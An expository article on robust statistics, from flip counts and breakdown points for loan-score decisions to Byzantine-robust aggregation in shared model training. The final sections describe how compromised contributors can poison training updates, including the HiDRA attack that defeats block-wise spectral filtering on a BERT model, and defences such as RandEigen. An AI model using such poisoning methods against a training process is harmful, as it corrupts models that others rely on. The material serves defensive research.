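A lender's yes-or-no decision can't go to infinity, so the flip count replaces the breakdown point. The flip count is the smallest number of compromised inputs that can change a particular decision. Zhang (1996) defined the equivalent for statistical tests, as a share of the inputs rather than a count. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) extends Zhang's definition to a wide class of tests. It also defines a version for numerical results, which is the smallest share of inputs that can move a result by a chosen amount. Setting that amount to infinity gives Donoho and Huber's definition of the breakdown point.

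On the nine loan scores, the most damaging attack replaces the lowest scores with 100. The lender refuses at 50 or more.

| Sources replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 46.1 | 46 |
| 1 | 52.7 | 47.4 | 47 |
| 2 | 59.1 | 55.4 | 49 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 50 |

One compromised source can flip the decision under the mean, two under the trimmed mean and three under the median. Three are enough for the median, despite its breakdown point of 5 of 9, because two honest sources had already given scores of 50 or more, so three more make a majority. The false scores don't have to be extreme, since three reports of exactly 50 would also bring the median to 50.

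Flip counts change with the honest scores, whereas the breakdown points of these three rules do not.

| Honest scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original nine | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All nine at 20 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Five at 20 and four at 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Breakdown point, for comparison | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

When every honest source agrees that the risk is low, an attacker has to compromise four sources to change the decision even under the mean, because each can add at most 80 points to a total that has to rise by 270. When the honest sources split five to four, no rule in the table survives a single compromised source. The choice of rule matters most between these two cases, when the honest result is fairly close to the threshold but most sources still agree on the decision.

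Trying every possible attack on a long list would be slow, but Ke and Avella Medina give an exact formula for rules that balance the pulls of their inputs, such as the median and Huber's rule. The attacker moves the m lowest inputs far above the rest, where each pulls upwards with full strength. The result reaches a target if those m pulls at least equal the net downward pull of the remaining inputs at the target. In the loan example, the target is 50 and every pull has a strength of one. If m is 2, five of the remaining scores are below 50 and one is above, so the net downward pull is 4 and two sources are not enough. If m is 3, four are below and one is above, so the net downward pull is 3 and three sources are enough.

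Rankings of language models are harder to check because the fit adjusts many scores at once. The deletion counts from Huang and colleagues are only upper limits, so fewer deletions might be enough to change a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, deleting three votes was enough to change which models made the top five.

Ke and Avella Medina also simulated tests of whether an average differs from zero. They measured the share of data an attacker would have to change to overturn a positive finding. This share rose with the size of the true effect. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 raised it only slightly.

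An operator can use a flip count even when some of the scores received may be false. Suppose the lender receives the list in which 100 has replaced 40. Its median is 47, and changing that decision would take two more replacements. The honest list differs from the received one in only one place, so it must lead to the same decision. More generally, if the received list has a flip count above k and the attacker controls at most k inputs, the honest inputs would have produced the same decision. The operator does not need to know which inputs are false, but the guarantee fails if the attacker may control more than k of them.

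### How far the median moves before it breaks

A breakdown point gives the share of bad inputs at which the possible shift becomes unlimited and leaves open how large the shift can be before that. The maximum-bias curve fills the gap by giving the largest possible shift for every share ε. The equation behind the median's influence function, (1 − ε)F(mₑ) = ½, already contains the exact answer. For normally distributed honest data it becomes

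maximum bias = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the standard normal distribution below it, and the units are standard deviations of the honest data. At 10% contamination, 1/(2 × 0.9) is 0.556, and the point with 55.6% of the distribution below it is 0.14.

This formula applies to Huber's model, in which an attacker can only add data. An attacker who can replace inputs and wants to raise the median will replace the lowest ones with high values. Half the data must still lie below the new median mₑ after a share ε moves from the bottom to the top, so F(mₑ) = ½ + ε.

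| Share of bad inputs | Shift in Huber's model | Shift if the attacker replaces the lowest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

Both columns become infinite at 50%, the breakdown point, but most of the increase comes near that point. The median can shift by a whole standard deviation at 40%, which someone who knew only that it "survives up to half" might not expect.

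Huber proved that, in his model, no translation-equivariant rule has a smaller maximum bias than the median. Loh sketches the proof, which again depends on two data sets that are shifted copies of each other. To the left of b, the median's maximum bias, the first data set follows the honest normal curve, centred on zero and scaled down to a share 1 − ε of the data. By the definition of b, this part contains exactly half of all the data. To the right of b, the data set follows the mirror image of the left part. The mirror image is at least as high as the honest curve everywhere there, so an attacker can produce it just by adding data. The finished curve is symmetric around b. The same construction on the other side gives an identical curve centred on −b.

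The honest data are centred at zero in both cases. Because one curve is the other shifted by 2b, a translation-equivariant rule must give results 2b apart, so at least one result is wrong by b or more. With 25% contamination, the two results differ by 0.86 standard deviations, and collecting more data does not change that difference.

*CRIMED* (2023) studies an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a noisy payoff. An attacker may have corrupted a share ε of these observations. If two options have true values no more than 2b apart, the attacker can make their observed payoffs look identical. At 10% contamination, the attacker can do this for any gap up to 0.28 standard deviations. For wider gaps, the paper proves that the algorithm does as well in the long run as any algorithm can, provided payoffs are normally distributed and ε is below one half.

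The median's advantage is also limited to single numbers. A model update is a list of d numbers, and taking the median of each coordinate separately still gives a breakdown point of one half. But an attacker can move each coordinate a little, and these small errors add up across the list. According to *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, the maximum bias of this rule is of order ε√d for normally distributed data with independent coordinates, while the best achievable error is of order ε. With a million parameters, √d is 1,000.

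*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) compares breakdown points with measured performance in a robot controller that combines several predictions of each movement. With averaging, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials, whether or not the weights were equal. The median and similar rules raised the success rate by at least 28 percentage points. The breakdown point correctly predicted that this advantage would fade as corruption spread, but not how large it would be, which varied by a factor of two between set-ups with the same fraction of unprotected time steps.

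Donoho and Huber's paper helped popularize high breakdown points, but Huber came to think that some people took them too seriously. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using a rule whose breakdown point is below 5%. An operator who expects one bad source in fifty gains little from a rule that survives twenty-four bad sources, and that rule may be less precise on clean data.

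## Medians, trimming and clipping, and what they cost in precision

One bad input can ruin the mean, while the median withstands almost half the inputs being bad but loses some of the information in honest data. An operator can also use one of the many rules statisticians have designed that lie between the two. Most have a setting, such as the share of inputs to drop, that moves the rule closer to the mean or the median.

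### How each rule treats an extreme input

The α-trimmed mean drops the lowest αn and the highest αn of the n inputs, rounding αn down, and averages the rest. When α is zero it is the mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. The winsorized mean replaces the lowest αn inputs with the lowest value that remains and the highest αn with the highest value that remains, then averages all n values. In the loan example, after 100 replaces 40, winsorizing one score at each end turns 100 into 51 and 42 into 44.

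Huber's rule leaves the inputs alone and caps their pull. It finds the value T at which the pulls cancel:

ψ(x₁ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0

Here ψ(r) equals r when r lies between −b and b, b when r is above that range, and −b when r is below it. A very large threshold b gives the mean and a very small one gives the median.

Statisticians usually set b as a multiple of the inputs' spread, so they need a measure of spread that an attacker can't inflate. The standard deviation is unsuitable because the false score of 100 raises it from 3.7 to 18.0. That puts 100 only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a filter with the common cut-off of 3 would keep it. No value among nine can be more than 2.67 standard deviations from their mean. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics Part 1*, gives a similar example with the logarithms of ten incomes, where a person earning about $4 million is only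 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. The median absolute deviation of the loan scores is 3 both before and after the attack. Multiplying it by 1.48 estimates the standard deviation of normal data, so setting b to 1.345 standard deviations makes it 6 points. The eight honest scores add up to 374 and the false score's deviation from T is capped at 6, so 374 − 8T + 6 = 0 and T is 47.5. Any false score of 53.5 or more gives the same answer.

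In a redescending rule, an input's pull on the result first grows with its distance r from the result, then shrinks, and is zero beyond some distance c. A common version, Tukey's bisquare, uses ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c. With the usual setting, c is about 21 points for the loan scores, so a false score of 100 has no effect. An attacker can move the result further with a moderate false score, since 56 moves it to 47.6 while 100 leaves it at 46.8. The equation can also have several solutions when the inputs form separate clusters, and the answer then depends on the software's starting value.

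Gradually reducing the influence of outlying values has an advantage over deleting them at a fixed cut-off. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) describes simulations in which deletion did about as well as the best rules when the bad values were far from the rest, but considerably worse when the data had somewhat more values than usual at moderate distances, where any line between good and bad is artificial.

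The median of means splits the inputs at random into k groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose the groups are (40, 47, 50), (42, 46, 51) and (44, 45, 49). Replacing 40 with 100 raises the first group's average from 45.7 to 65.7, but the median of the three averages moves only from 46 to 46.3. Two false scores in different groups could move the median much further.

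| Rule | Honest scores | After 100 replaces 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46.0 | 52.7 |
| Trimmed mean, one score dropped at each end | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Winsorized mean, one score replaced at each end | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Huber's rule, pull capped at 6 points | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Bisquare, no pull beyond 21 points | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Median of means, three groups | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Median | 46.0 | 47.0 |

### Clipping to a fixed range

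A simpler design clips every input to a range that the operator has fixed in advance, then takes the mean:

result = (1/n) · Σ max(−C, min(C, xᵢ))

Each term lies between −C and C, whatever its input is. Replacing one input changes one term by at most 2C, so the result moves by at most 2C/n. Replacing k inputs moves it by at most 2kC/n.

If the lender centers the clipping range on 46 and sets C to 10, scores below 36 count as 36 and scores above 56 count as 56. One source can then move the result by at most 20/9, or 2.2 points, whatever the honest scores are. With five scores of 20 and four of 80, one change can move the median by 60 points, but it moves the clipped mean only from 44.9 to 47.1. Differentially private methods, which hide whether any one record is in a dataset, add random noise to clipped averages like this one.

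The operator has to choose the range without looking at the inputs, so the rule's result can be far off. For example, if all nine honest sources gave 90, the rule would return 56. Huber's rule avoids this by measuring distances from its own result, which follows the bulk of the data, but it does not guarantee that one input's effect is small on every dataset.

### Huber's argument for a rule in between

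In 1964 Huber worked out which rule does best when the contamination is as harmful as possible. The argument works like a game. Honest inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a share ε of the inputs follows any symmetric distribution the attacker likes. The attacker tries to make the result's variance large, and the designer picks a rule to keep it small. With many inputs the variance is V/n, where

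V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

E is an average over all the inputs, honest and false, and ψ′ is the slope of the pull.

For the mean, ψ(r) = r, and V is (1 − ε) plus ε times the average square of the attacker's values, which has no upper limit. Under Huber's rule, a false input adds at most b² to the average in the numerator. The attacker does the most damage by putting every false input beyond b, no matter how far, because the slope there is zero and the input adds nothing to the average in the denominator.

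The designer still has to choose b. A small b limits the attacker but throws away information from honest inputs. Loh gives the condition for the best choice, which for normal data is

1/(1 − ε) = (share of a normal distribution within ±b) + 2φ(b)/b

where φ(b) is the height of the normal curve at b.

No other rule can guarantee a smaller V, because the attacker can choose false inputs so that the data as a whole follow the honest normal curve between −b and b and fall off exponentially outside that range. For data of that shape, Huber's rule is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and in large samples its variance is the smallest attainable. The table gives the resulting thresholds and compares the worst cases for Huber's rule and the median.

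| Share of bad inputs | Best threshold b | Worst V, Huber's rule | Worst V, median | Worst V, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.60 | no limit |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.74 | no limit |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.94 | no limit |
| 25% | 0.77 | 2.40 | 2.79 | no limit |

The common default of 1.345 is the best choice for about 6% contamination.

The argument assumes that the attacker's values are symmetric and only add noise, but a real attacker would push the result to one side. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated normal data with all the bad values 4 standard deviations out on the same side. They used Huber's rule with threshold 1.345 to compute intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. When 10% of the values were bad, the intervals contained it 91% of the time for 20 inputs, 67% for 100 and 39% for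 200, because more data made the intervals narrower but left them centred on the wrong value.

Fraiman and colleagues then looked for the rule with the shortest interval that also stays valid under one-sided contamination. They found almost exactly Huber's rule again, but with a smaller threshold that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. For 95% intervals with 10% contamination, the threshold is 0.79 for 20 inputs, 0.53 for 100 and 0.34 for 500. A smaller threshold brings the rule closer to the median, which has the smallest maximum bias, and bias is most of the error once there are enough inputs to average out the noise. The default of 1.345 suits accidental errors, but an operator who expects an attacker and combines hundreds of inputs should probably use a rule much closer to the median.

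### The price on clean data

A rule's efficiency is the variance of the best rule divided by the variance of that rule. *Notes on robust statistics* (2025) explains that a less efficient rule needs more inputs to reach the same variance. For normal data, the best rule is the mean, and the median's efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%. The median therefore needs π/2 times as many inputs as the mean, or about 1,571 honest inputs where the mean needs 1,000.

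The table's efficiencies for Huber's rule and the bisquare come from Rousseeuw. Those for the trimmed means follow from the formula in *The asymptotic variance of trimmed mean of a normal(0,1) distribution*. The fourth column gives the gross-error sensitivity, which is the largest absolute value of the influence function.

| Rule | Efficiency | Extra data needed | Largest influence | Breakdown point |
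|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | none | no limit | 0 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 97% | 3% | 1.83 | 5% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 94% | 6% | 1.60 | 10% |
| 20% trimmed mean | 87% | 14% | 1.40 | 20% |
| 25% trimmed mean | 84% | 20% | 1.35 | 25% |
| Huber's rule, threshold 1.345 | 95% | 5% | 1.64 | 50% |
| Bisquare, c = 4.685 | 95% | 5% | 1.77 | 50% |
| Median | 64% | 57% | 1.25 | 50% |

Most of the protection requires little extra data. Moving from the mean to Huber's rule requires 5% more data for the same precision and reduces one input's maximum influence from unlimited to 1.64. Moving on to the median requires a further 49% and lowers the maximum only to 1.25. Other rules can't improve much on this trade-off. Hampel proved, in a theorem Loh presents, that among rules that balance pulls, Huber's has the smallest variance on normal data for any given limit on influence.

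A trimmed mean that drops about 9% from each end has the same influence function as Huber's rule at 1.345, and so the same efficiency. But it breaks down when 9% of the inputs are bad, while Huber's rule withstands bad inputs until they make up half the total, provided the measure of spread does too. An operator who can handle the extra computation has little reason to prefer trimming on normal data.

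The median of means is less efficient than the mean because group averages are close to normally distributed, and the median is an inefficient estimator for normal data. With three groups, its efficiency on normal data is 74%. As the number of groups grows, its variance approaches π/2 times that of the mean, according to *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019), so its efficiency falls toward 64%, the same as the ordinary median's.

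### Data on which the robust rule is more precise

These losses of precision all assume normal data. Hampel repeats an example from the statistician John Tukey in which nine tenths of the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the other tenth have a standard deviation of 3. None of the inputs is falsified, and all of them centre on the right value. The mean has a variance of 1.80/n, half of which comes from the wider tenth. The median has the same variance, so it is as precise as the mean here. The 10% trimmed mean has a variance of 1.30/n, and the mean would need 39% more data to match it.

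A mixture like this is hard to tell from normal data by eye, but it probably describes careful measurements better than the normal distribution does. Hampel cites an analysis of nine long series of careful observations whose errors had somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. For such errors, the mean's efficiency is between 80% and 93%. On data with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, the median is the best rule, and the mean needs twice as many inputs to match its precision.

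One of Hampel's examples uses ten measurements from a 1905 study of two sleeping drugs, measurements that textbooks had often presented as normally distributed. Nine of the ten differences in extra sleep between the drugs were between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth was 4.6. The mean is 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 2.46. The 20% trimmed mean is 1.33, with an approximate interval from 0.87 to 1.79, about half as wide. Even the median's interval, from 0.8 to 2.4, is slightly narrower than the mean's. The value of 4.6 accounts for most of the difference because it raises both the mean and its estimated error.

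Heavy tails matter most when the acceptable probability of error, δ, is small. If we know only that the data have standard deviation σ, the mean of n inputs is guaranteed to be within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the median of means, with 8 ln(1/δ) groups, is within σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with the same probability. Each group's average has at least a three-in-four chance of being within that distance, and the median can be further off only if at least half the averages are. The chance of that many failures falls exponentially with the number of groups.

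At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the error limit is 31.6σ/√n for the mean and 14.9σ/√n for the median of means. At 1 in 20, the mean has the better guarantee, with a limit of 4.5σ/√n compared with 9.8σ/√n. The two limits are equal at a failure rate of about 1 in 160.

### Rare losses that are real

In every case so far, the honest data were symmetric or nearly symmetric, so the mean and the median estimated the same number. On skewed data they estimate different numbers, and collecting more data doesn't remove the difference. This seems to me the most serious objection to robust rules, since a lender or an insurer usually needs the mean.

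Suppose a lender wants to know its average loss per loan. Of 100 past loans, it lost nothing on 90, $1,000 on each of 8 and $50,000 on each of 2. The mean loss is $1,080, and the lender will lose money if it charges less than this per loan to cover defaults.

| Rule | Estimated loss per loan |
|---|---|
| Mean | $1,080 |
| 5% trimmed mean | $56 |
| 10% trimmed mean | $0 |
| Median of means, ten groups of ten | $200 at most |
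| Median | $0 |

Huber's rule does no better than the median with its usual threshold, which is a multiple of the losses' median absolute deviation. Most of the losses are zero, so the deviation and the threshold are zero too, and the rule reduces to the median.

Hampel concedes the point for incomes, which have practically no upper limit. He says that anyone who needs the expected value must take great care over the largest incomes "and otherwise hope and pray". He also argues that people often want a typical value from the bulk of the data, in which case the mean is the wrong target. That is reasonable for measurements with occasional blunders, but it doesn't help the lender, whose total loss is the mean multiplied by the number of loans.

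One response is to clip less. Losses can't be negative, so if each loss is clipped at a cap, one false record among 100 can move the estimate by at most a hundredth of the cap.

| Cap | Estimate | Real loss left out | Largest effect of one false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $980 | $10 |
| $10,000 | $280 | $800 | $100 |
| $50,000 | $1,080 | $0 | $500 |
| None | $1,080 | $0 | no limit |

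With 10,000 loans in the same proportions, the $50,000 cap would limit a false record's effect on the mean to $5, while the $10,000 cap would still leave $800 out of it. A larger dataset therefore justifies a higher cap. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a rule that works this way. It sets the cut-offs from half of the data, clips the other half to them and takes the mean. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 48 values in the first half lie beyond each cut-off, whether that half contains a thousand values or a million. As the dataset grows, the share of clipped values and the bias therefore both shrink towards zero. But an attacker who controls a fixed share of the inputs also supplies more false values, and eventually there are enough of them in the first half to exceed the 48 and set a cut-off themselves.

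The median of means also needs large groups. A random group of ten loans has an 82% chance of containing no $50,000 loss, so most group averages don't reflect these losses, and neither does their median. Adding more groups of ten does not help, even with a million loans. Each group needs at least 35 loans for most groups to contain a large loss. With only 100 loans, that leaves two groups, and a single false record can ruin the result. Lugosi and Mendelson's error bound has the same conflict, because one part of it grows with both the skewness of the data and the number of groups, yet tolerating more compromised inputs requires more groups.

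Some of the difficulty would remain under any rule. If 2% of all loans lead to a large loss, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and then even the mean misses them. An attacker adds to the problem. Suppose the lender knows that two of the 100 records above may be false. If the two large losses are real, the honest mean is $1,080. If an attacker used them to replace the records of two loans that lost nothing, the honest mean is $80. Any rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least $500 in one of them. The lender can do better only with information from outside the list, and two loans are few enough to check by hand.

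## Training with contributors who may send anything

The rules in the last section combine single numbers. In shared training, a server combines updates from n contributors, and each update is a list of d numbers, one for each model parameter. A plain average fails here as it did for the loan scores, because one contributor who knows the other updates can make the average equal any list of d numbers.

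Researchers call such contributors Byzantine after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. The word also covers machines that send nonsense because of a hardware fault. A trusted server makes shared training easier than the generals' problem, because the contributors don't have to agree on anything. But loyal generals can all send the same message, whereas honest contributors compute their updates from different random batches of data, so their updates differ and a false one can go unnoticed among them.

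### One round of robust training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is training in which each gradient comes from a small random batch. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which each round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model, xₜ, to all n contributors.
2. Each honest contributor i computes a gradient gᵢ on a random batch of its own data.
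3. It updates a running average of its gradients, called local momentum: mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ. The number β lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice.
4. It sends mᵢ to the server. Up to f compromised contributors send whatever they like.
5. The server combines the n vectors with a robust aggregation rule F.
6. The server updates the model: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(m₁, …, mₙ).

With β = 0, every honest contributor sends its latest gradient. The aim is a model with a low average loss on the honest contributors' data, but the server can't compute that average without knowing who is honest, so it has to rely on F to stay close to the average of the honest vectors in every round.

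### Rules for whole updates

The simplest rules handle each of an update's d coordinates separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the contributors' values, while the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. Either rule may return a combination of values that no contributor sent.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n updates. Each update pulls the result towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is, as in the ordinary one-dimensional median.

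Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, returns one of the updates unchanged. A slightly simplified version adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f nearest neighbours (counting the update itself) and picks the update with the smallest total. Comparing every pair of updates takes time proportional to n². MultiKrum averages the m updates with the smallest totals, where m is often n − f.

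Centered clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where ‖xᵢ − v‖ is the distance from v to update xᵢ. Updates within a distance τ of v count in full, and the rule shortens the rest to length τ without changing their direction. For a given v, replacing one update moves the result by at most 2τ/n. This is the clipped mean of the last section with a centre that moves as training goes on.

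Suppose four honest contributors send (0, 2), (2, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 1), whose average is (2, 2), and a fifth sends (10, −6). In the table, f is 1, MultiKrum averages four updates, and centered clipping starts from (2, 3) with τ = 3.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3.6, 0.4) | 2.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (2.7, 1.3) | 0.9 |
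| Geometric median | (2.1, 1.1) | 0.9 |
| Krum | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| Centered clipping | (2.4, 1.8) | 0.5 |
| MultiKrum | (2, 2) | 0 |

MultiKrum looks perfect only because the false update is far enough from the others for the rule to exclude it. The rule would include a closer false update in the average.

### The robustness coefficient

One example can't rank the rules, since an attacker would choose different values for each. Breakdown points don't rank them well either, because they show only whether the error stays finite. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a finer measure. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if

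‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

for every possible list of updates and every set S of n − f of them. The set S stands for the honest contributors, x̄_S is their average, and the sum runs over the members of S. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which set is the honest one.

The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. The square root of that variance, the honest spread, is roughly how far a typical honest update lies from the honest average. The worst-case error is then √κ times the honest spread. If all the honest updates are identical, the spread is zero and the rule must return their common value exactly.

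No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses one list of numbers that a server could receive in two different situations. For example, suppose that one of ten contributors is compromised, and that nine send 0 and one sends 1.

If the 1 is false, the honest updates are all 0, so their variance is zero and the rule must return 0. If one of the zeros is false instead, the honest updates are eight zeros and a 1, with an average of 1/9 and a variance of 8/81. The rule receives the same list, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 1/81. Dividing by the variance gives κ ≥ 1/8. The worst-case error is therefore at least 0.35 times the standard deviation of the honest updates, whatever rule the server uses.

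| Compromised contributors out of 10 | Smallest possible κ | Worst-case error, as a multiple of the honest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 5 | no rule works | no limit |

With four compromised contributors, even the best aggregation rule can produce an update further from the honest average than a typical honest update is. The server would often do better using the update of one randomly chosen honest contributor, but it can't tell which contributors are honest.

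The same list also shows that protection can add error when nobody attacks. If all ten contributors are honest, the average is 0.1 and the spread is 0.3, but a rule that guards against one bad contributor still has to return 0. Its error is a third of the spread. In general, the squared error with no attacker can reach f/(n − f) times the variance, a result Ruan and colleagues credit to Yang and others. An operator who sets f high to be safe therefore accepts a larger possible error in every round, even when there is no attack.

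### How the rules compare

The known limits on κ for ten contributors, one of them compromised, are below. The limits for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and the others come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, averaging nine updates | 0.5 | 2.62 |
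| Coordinate-wise median | 0.8 | 5.06 |
| Geometric median | 0.8 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 0.8 | 6.56 |

The last three rules can land far from the honest average when honest updates split nearly evenly. Suppose four honest contributors send −1 and five send 1, and the compromised one also sends 1. The honest average is 0.11, but all three rules return 1 because most of the updates are 1. Their error is 0.89 against an honest spread of 0.99, so κ is at least 0.8. Recruiting more contributors doesn't help, since a near-even split can occur in a group of any size. The trimmed mean averages most of the values on both sides, and its κ falls towards zero as the share of compromised contributors does.

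MultiKrum has a different worst case. Let one honest contributor send −1 and eight send 0, and let the compromised one send 0.99. The false update is slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1 is, so MultiKrum discards the −1 and keeps the 0.99. Its result is 0.11 when the honest average is −0.11. That error is twice as large as the one in the universal proof, which makes κ four times as large, or 4f/(n − 2f) in general. (The formula requires fewer than a third of the contributors to be compromised.)

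Bareilles and colleagues call their result the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This is true for κ, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a guarantee for a slightly adapted MultiKrum under a related criterion. Engineers already preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it did better in tests. The new bounds are consistent with that preference but don't prove it right, because the ranges for the two methods overlap. When four of ten contributors are compromised, the range is 2 to 17.5 for Krum and 2 to 17.3 for MultiKrum.

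Allouah and colleagues propose an extra step, nearest-neighbour mixing, that can improve the weaker rules. The server replaces every update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before applying the rule. This changes the rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For the coordinate-wise median, mixing lowers the bound on the coefficient from 4.1 to 0.4 when one contributor in 100 is compromised, but doesn't lower it when one in ten is.

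Uneven splits among honest updates also occur in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 16 honest contributors and no attacker, using a dataset in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Each gradient came from a single image. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits. Most updates came from those two digits, so the rules treated the other eight as outliers, the same problem as with the rare but real losses in the last section. The trimmed mean and centered clipping were not limited in this way.

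### Many small errors in one update

An update can look normal in every coordinate and still be harmful as a whole. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and the honest values for each are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that 10% of the contributors are compromised and each sends 1 in every coordinate. Each false value is only one standard deviation from the mean. The whole false update lies 100 from the honest average (the square root of 10,000), which is about as far as a typical honest update.

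The honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel out when the server averages them, but the false ones all point the same way. They move the mean by 0.1 in each coordinate, a total distance of 10 over 10,000 coordinates. They move the coordinate-wise median further, by 0.14 in each coordinate or 14 in total, because ordinary-looking values affect a median more than they affect a mean. If the true average gradient has a length of 5, either shift is big enough to send the training step the wrong way.

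With a million parameters the shifts would be ten times as large, in line with the √d growth mentioned under breakdown points, but κ for the coordinate-wise median doesn't depend on d. These statements are consistent because they compare the error with different spreads. κ uses the spread of the honest updates over all coordinates together, which is 100 in the example above, so a shift of 14 counts as small. Papers that report an error of order √d use the spread along the single direction in which the honest updates vary most, which is about 1 if there are enough contributors.

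A stricter rule can use the difference between those two spreads. Along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, honest updates lie within a few units of zero, while the false ones are at 100. The variance of all updates along that direction is about 900, compared with 1 for the honest updates alone. The task is to find this direction, because the false updates are easy to identify along it.

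### Spectral filtering

In spectral filtering, the server computes the covariance matrix of the contributors' updates, a table with an entry for each pair of parameters, and finds its dominant eigenvector, the direction along which the updates vary most. It measures how far each update lies from the mean in that direction and removes each one with a probability proportional to that distance, scaled so that the furthest update is always removed. It then repeats these steps on the remaining updates until the largest variance in any direction falls below a threshold.

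The method works because a shift in the average requires extra variance. To move the average by a distance s, a share ε of the updates must lie about s/ε away in a common direction, which adds roughly s²/ε to the variance in that direction. Once no direction has an unusually large variance, no large shift can remain. The filter also removes some honest updates, but losing a few hardly moves the average.

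This filtering takes too much computation for large models. For a model with a billion parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, and the server would have to analyse it again after every removal. Working versions therefore cut each update into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates and filter the blocks separately. But small shifts in many blocks add up, just as small shifts in many coordinates did in the original problem. The threshold also depends on the variance of honest updates, which the server may not know. An attack called HiDRA exploits both the separate filtering of blocks and the fixed threshold.

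*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster filter called RandEigen. It multiplies each update by a random matrix, which compresses the update to a few thousand numbers at most while keeping the distances between updates roughly the same. It then uses a fast approximate method to find the dominant direction among the compressed updates. When it removes a compressed update, it also removes the full one. It stops when the largest variance stops changing, so it needs no threshold. The running time is nearly proportional to n × d, the size of the input.

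Their main tests used 100 contributors, 20 of them compromised, and a network of about 260,000 parameters for recognising handwritten digits.

| Aggregation | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under HiDRA | Time per round under HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94.5% | 10.0% | under 0.01 seconds |
| Spectral filtering in blocks | 93.0% | 9.8% | 37 seconds |
| RandEigen | 94.5% | 93.4% | 2.1 seconds |

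Guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy. Under the same attack, BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters, reached 92.7% accuracy with RandEigen and 43.7% with filtering in blocks on a task of classifying the sentiment of sentences. With no attack, accuracy was two percentage points lower with RandEigen than with the mean. In the tests, RandEigen kept working until about a third of the contributors were compromised.

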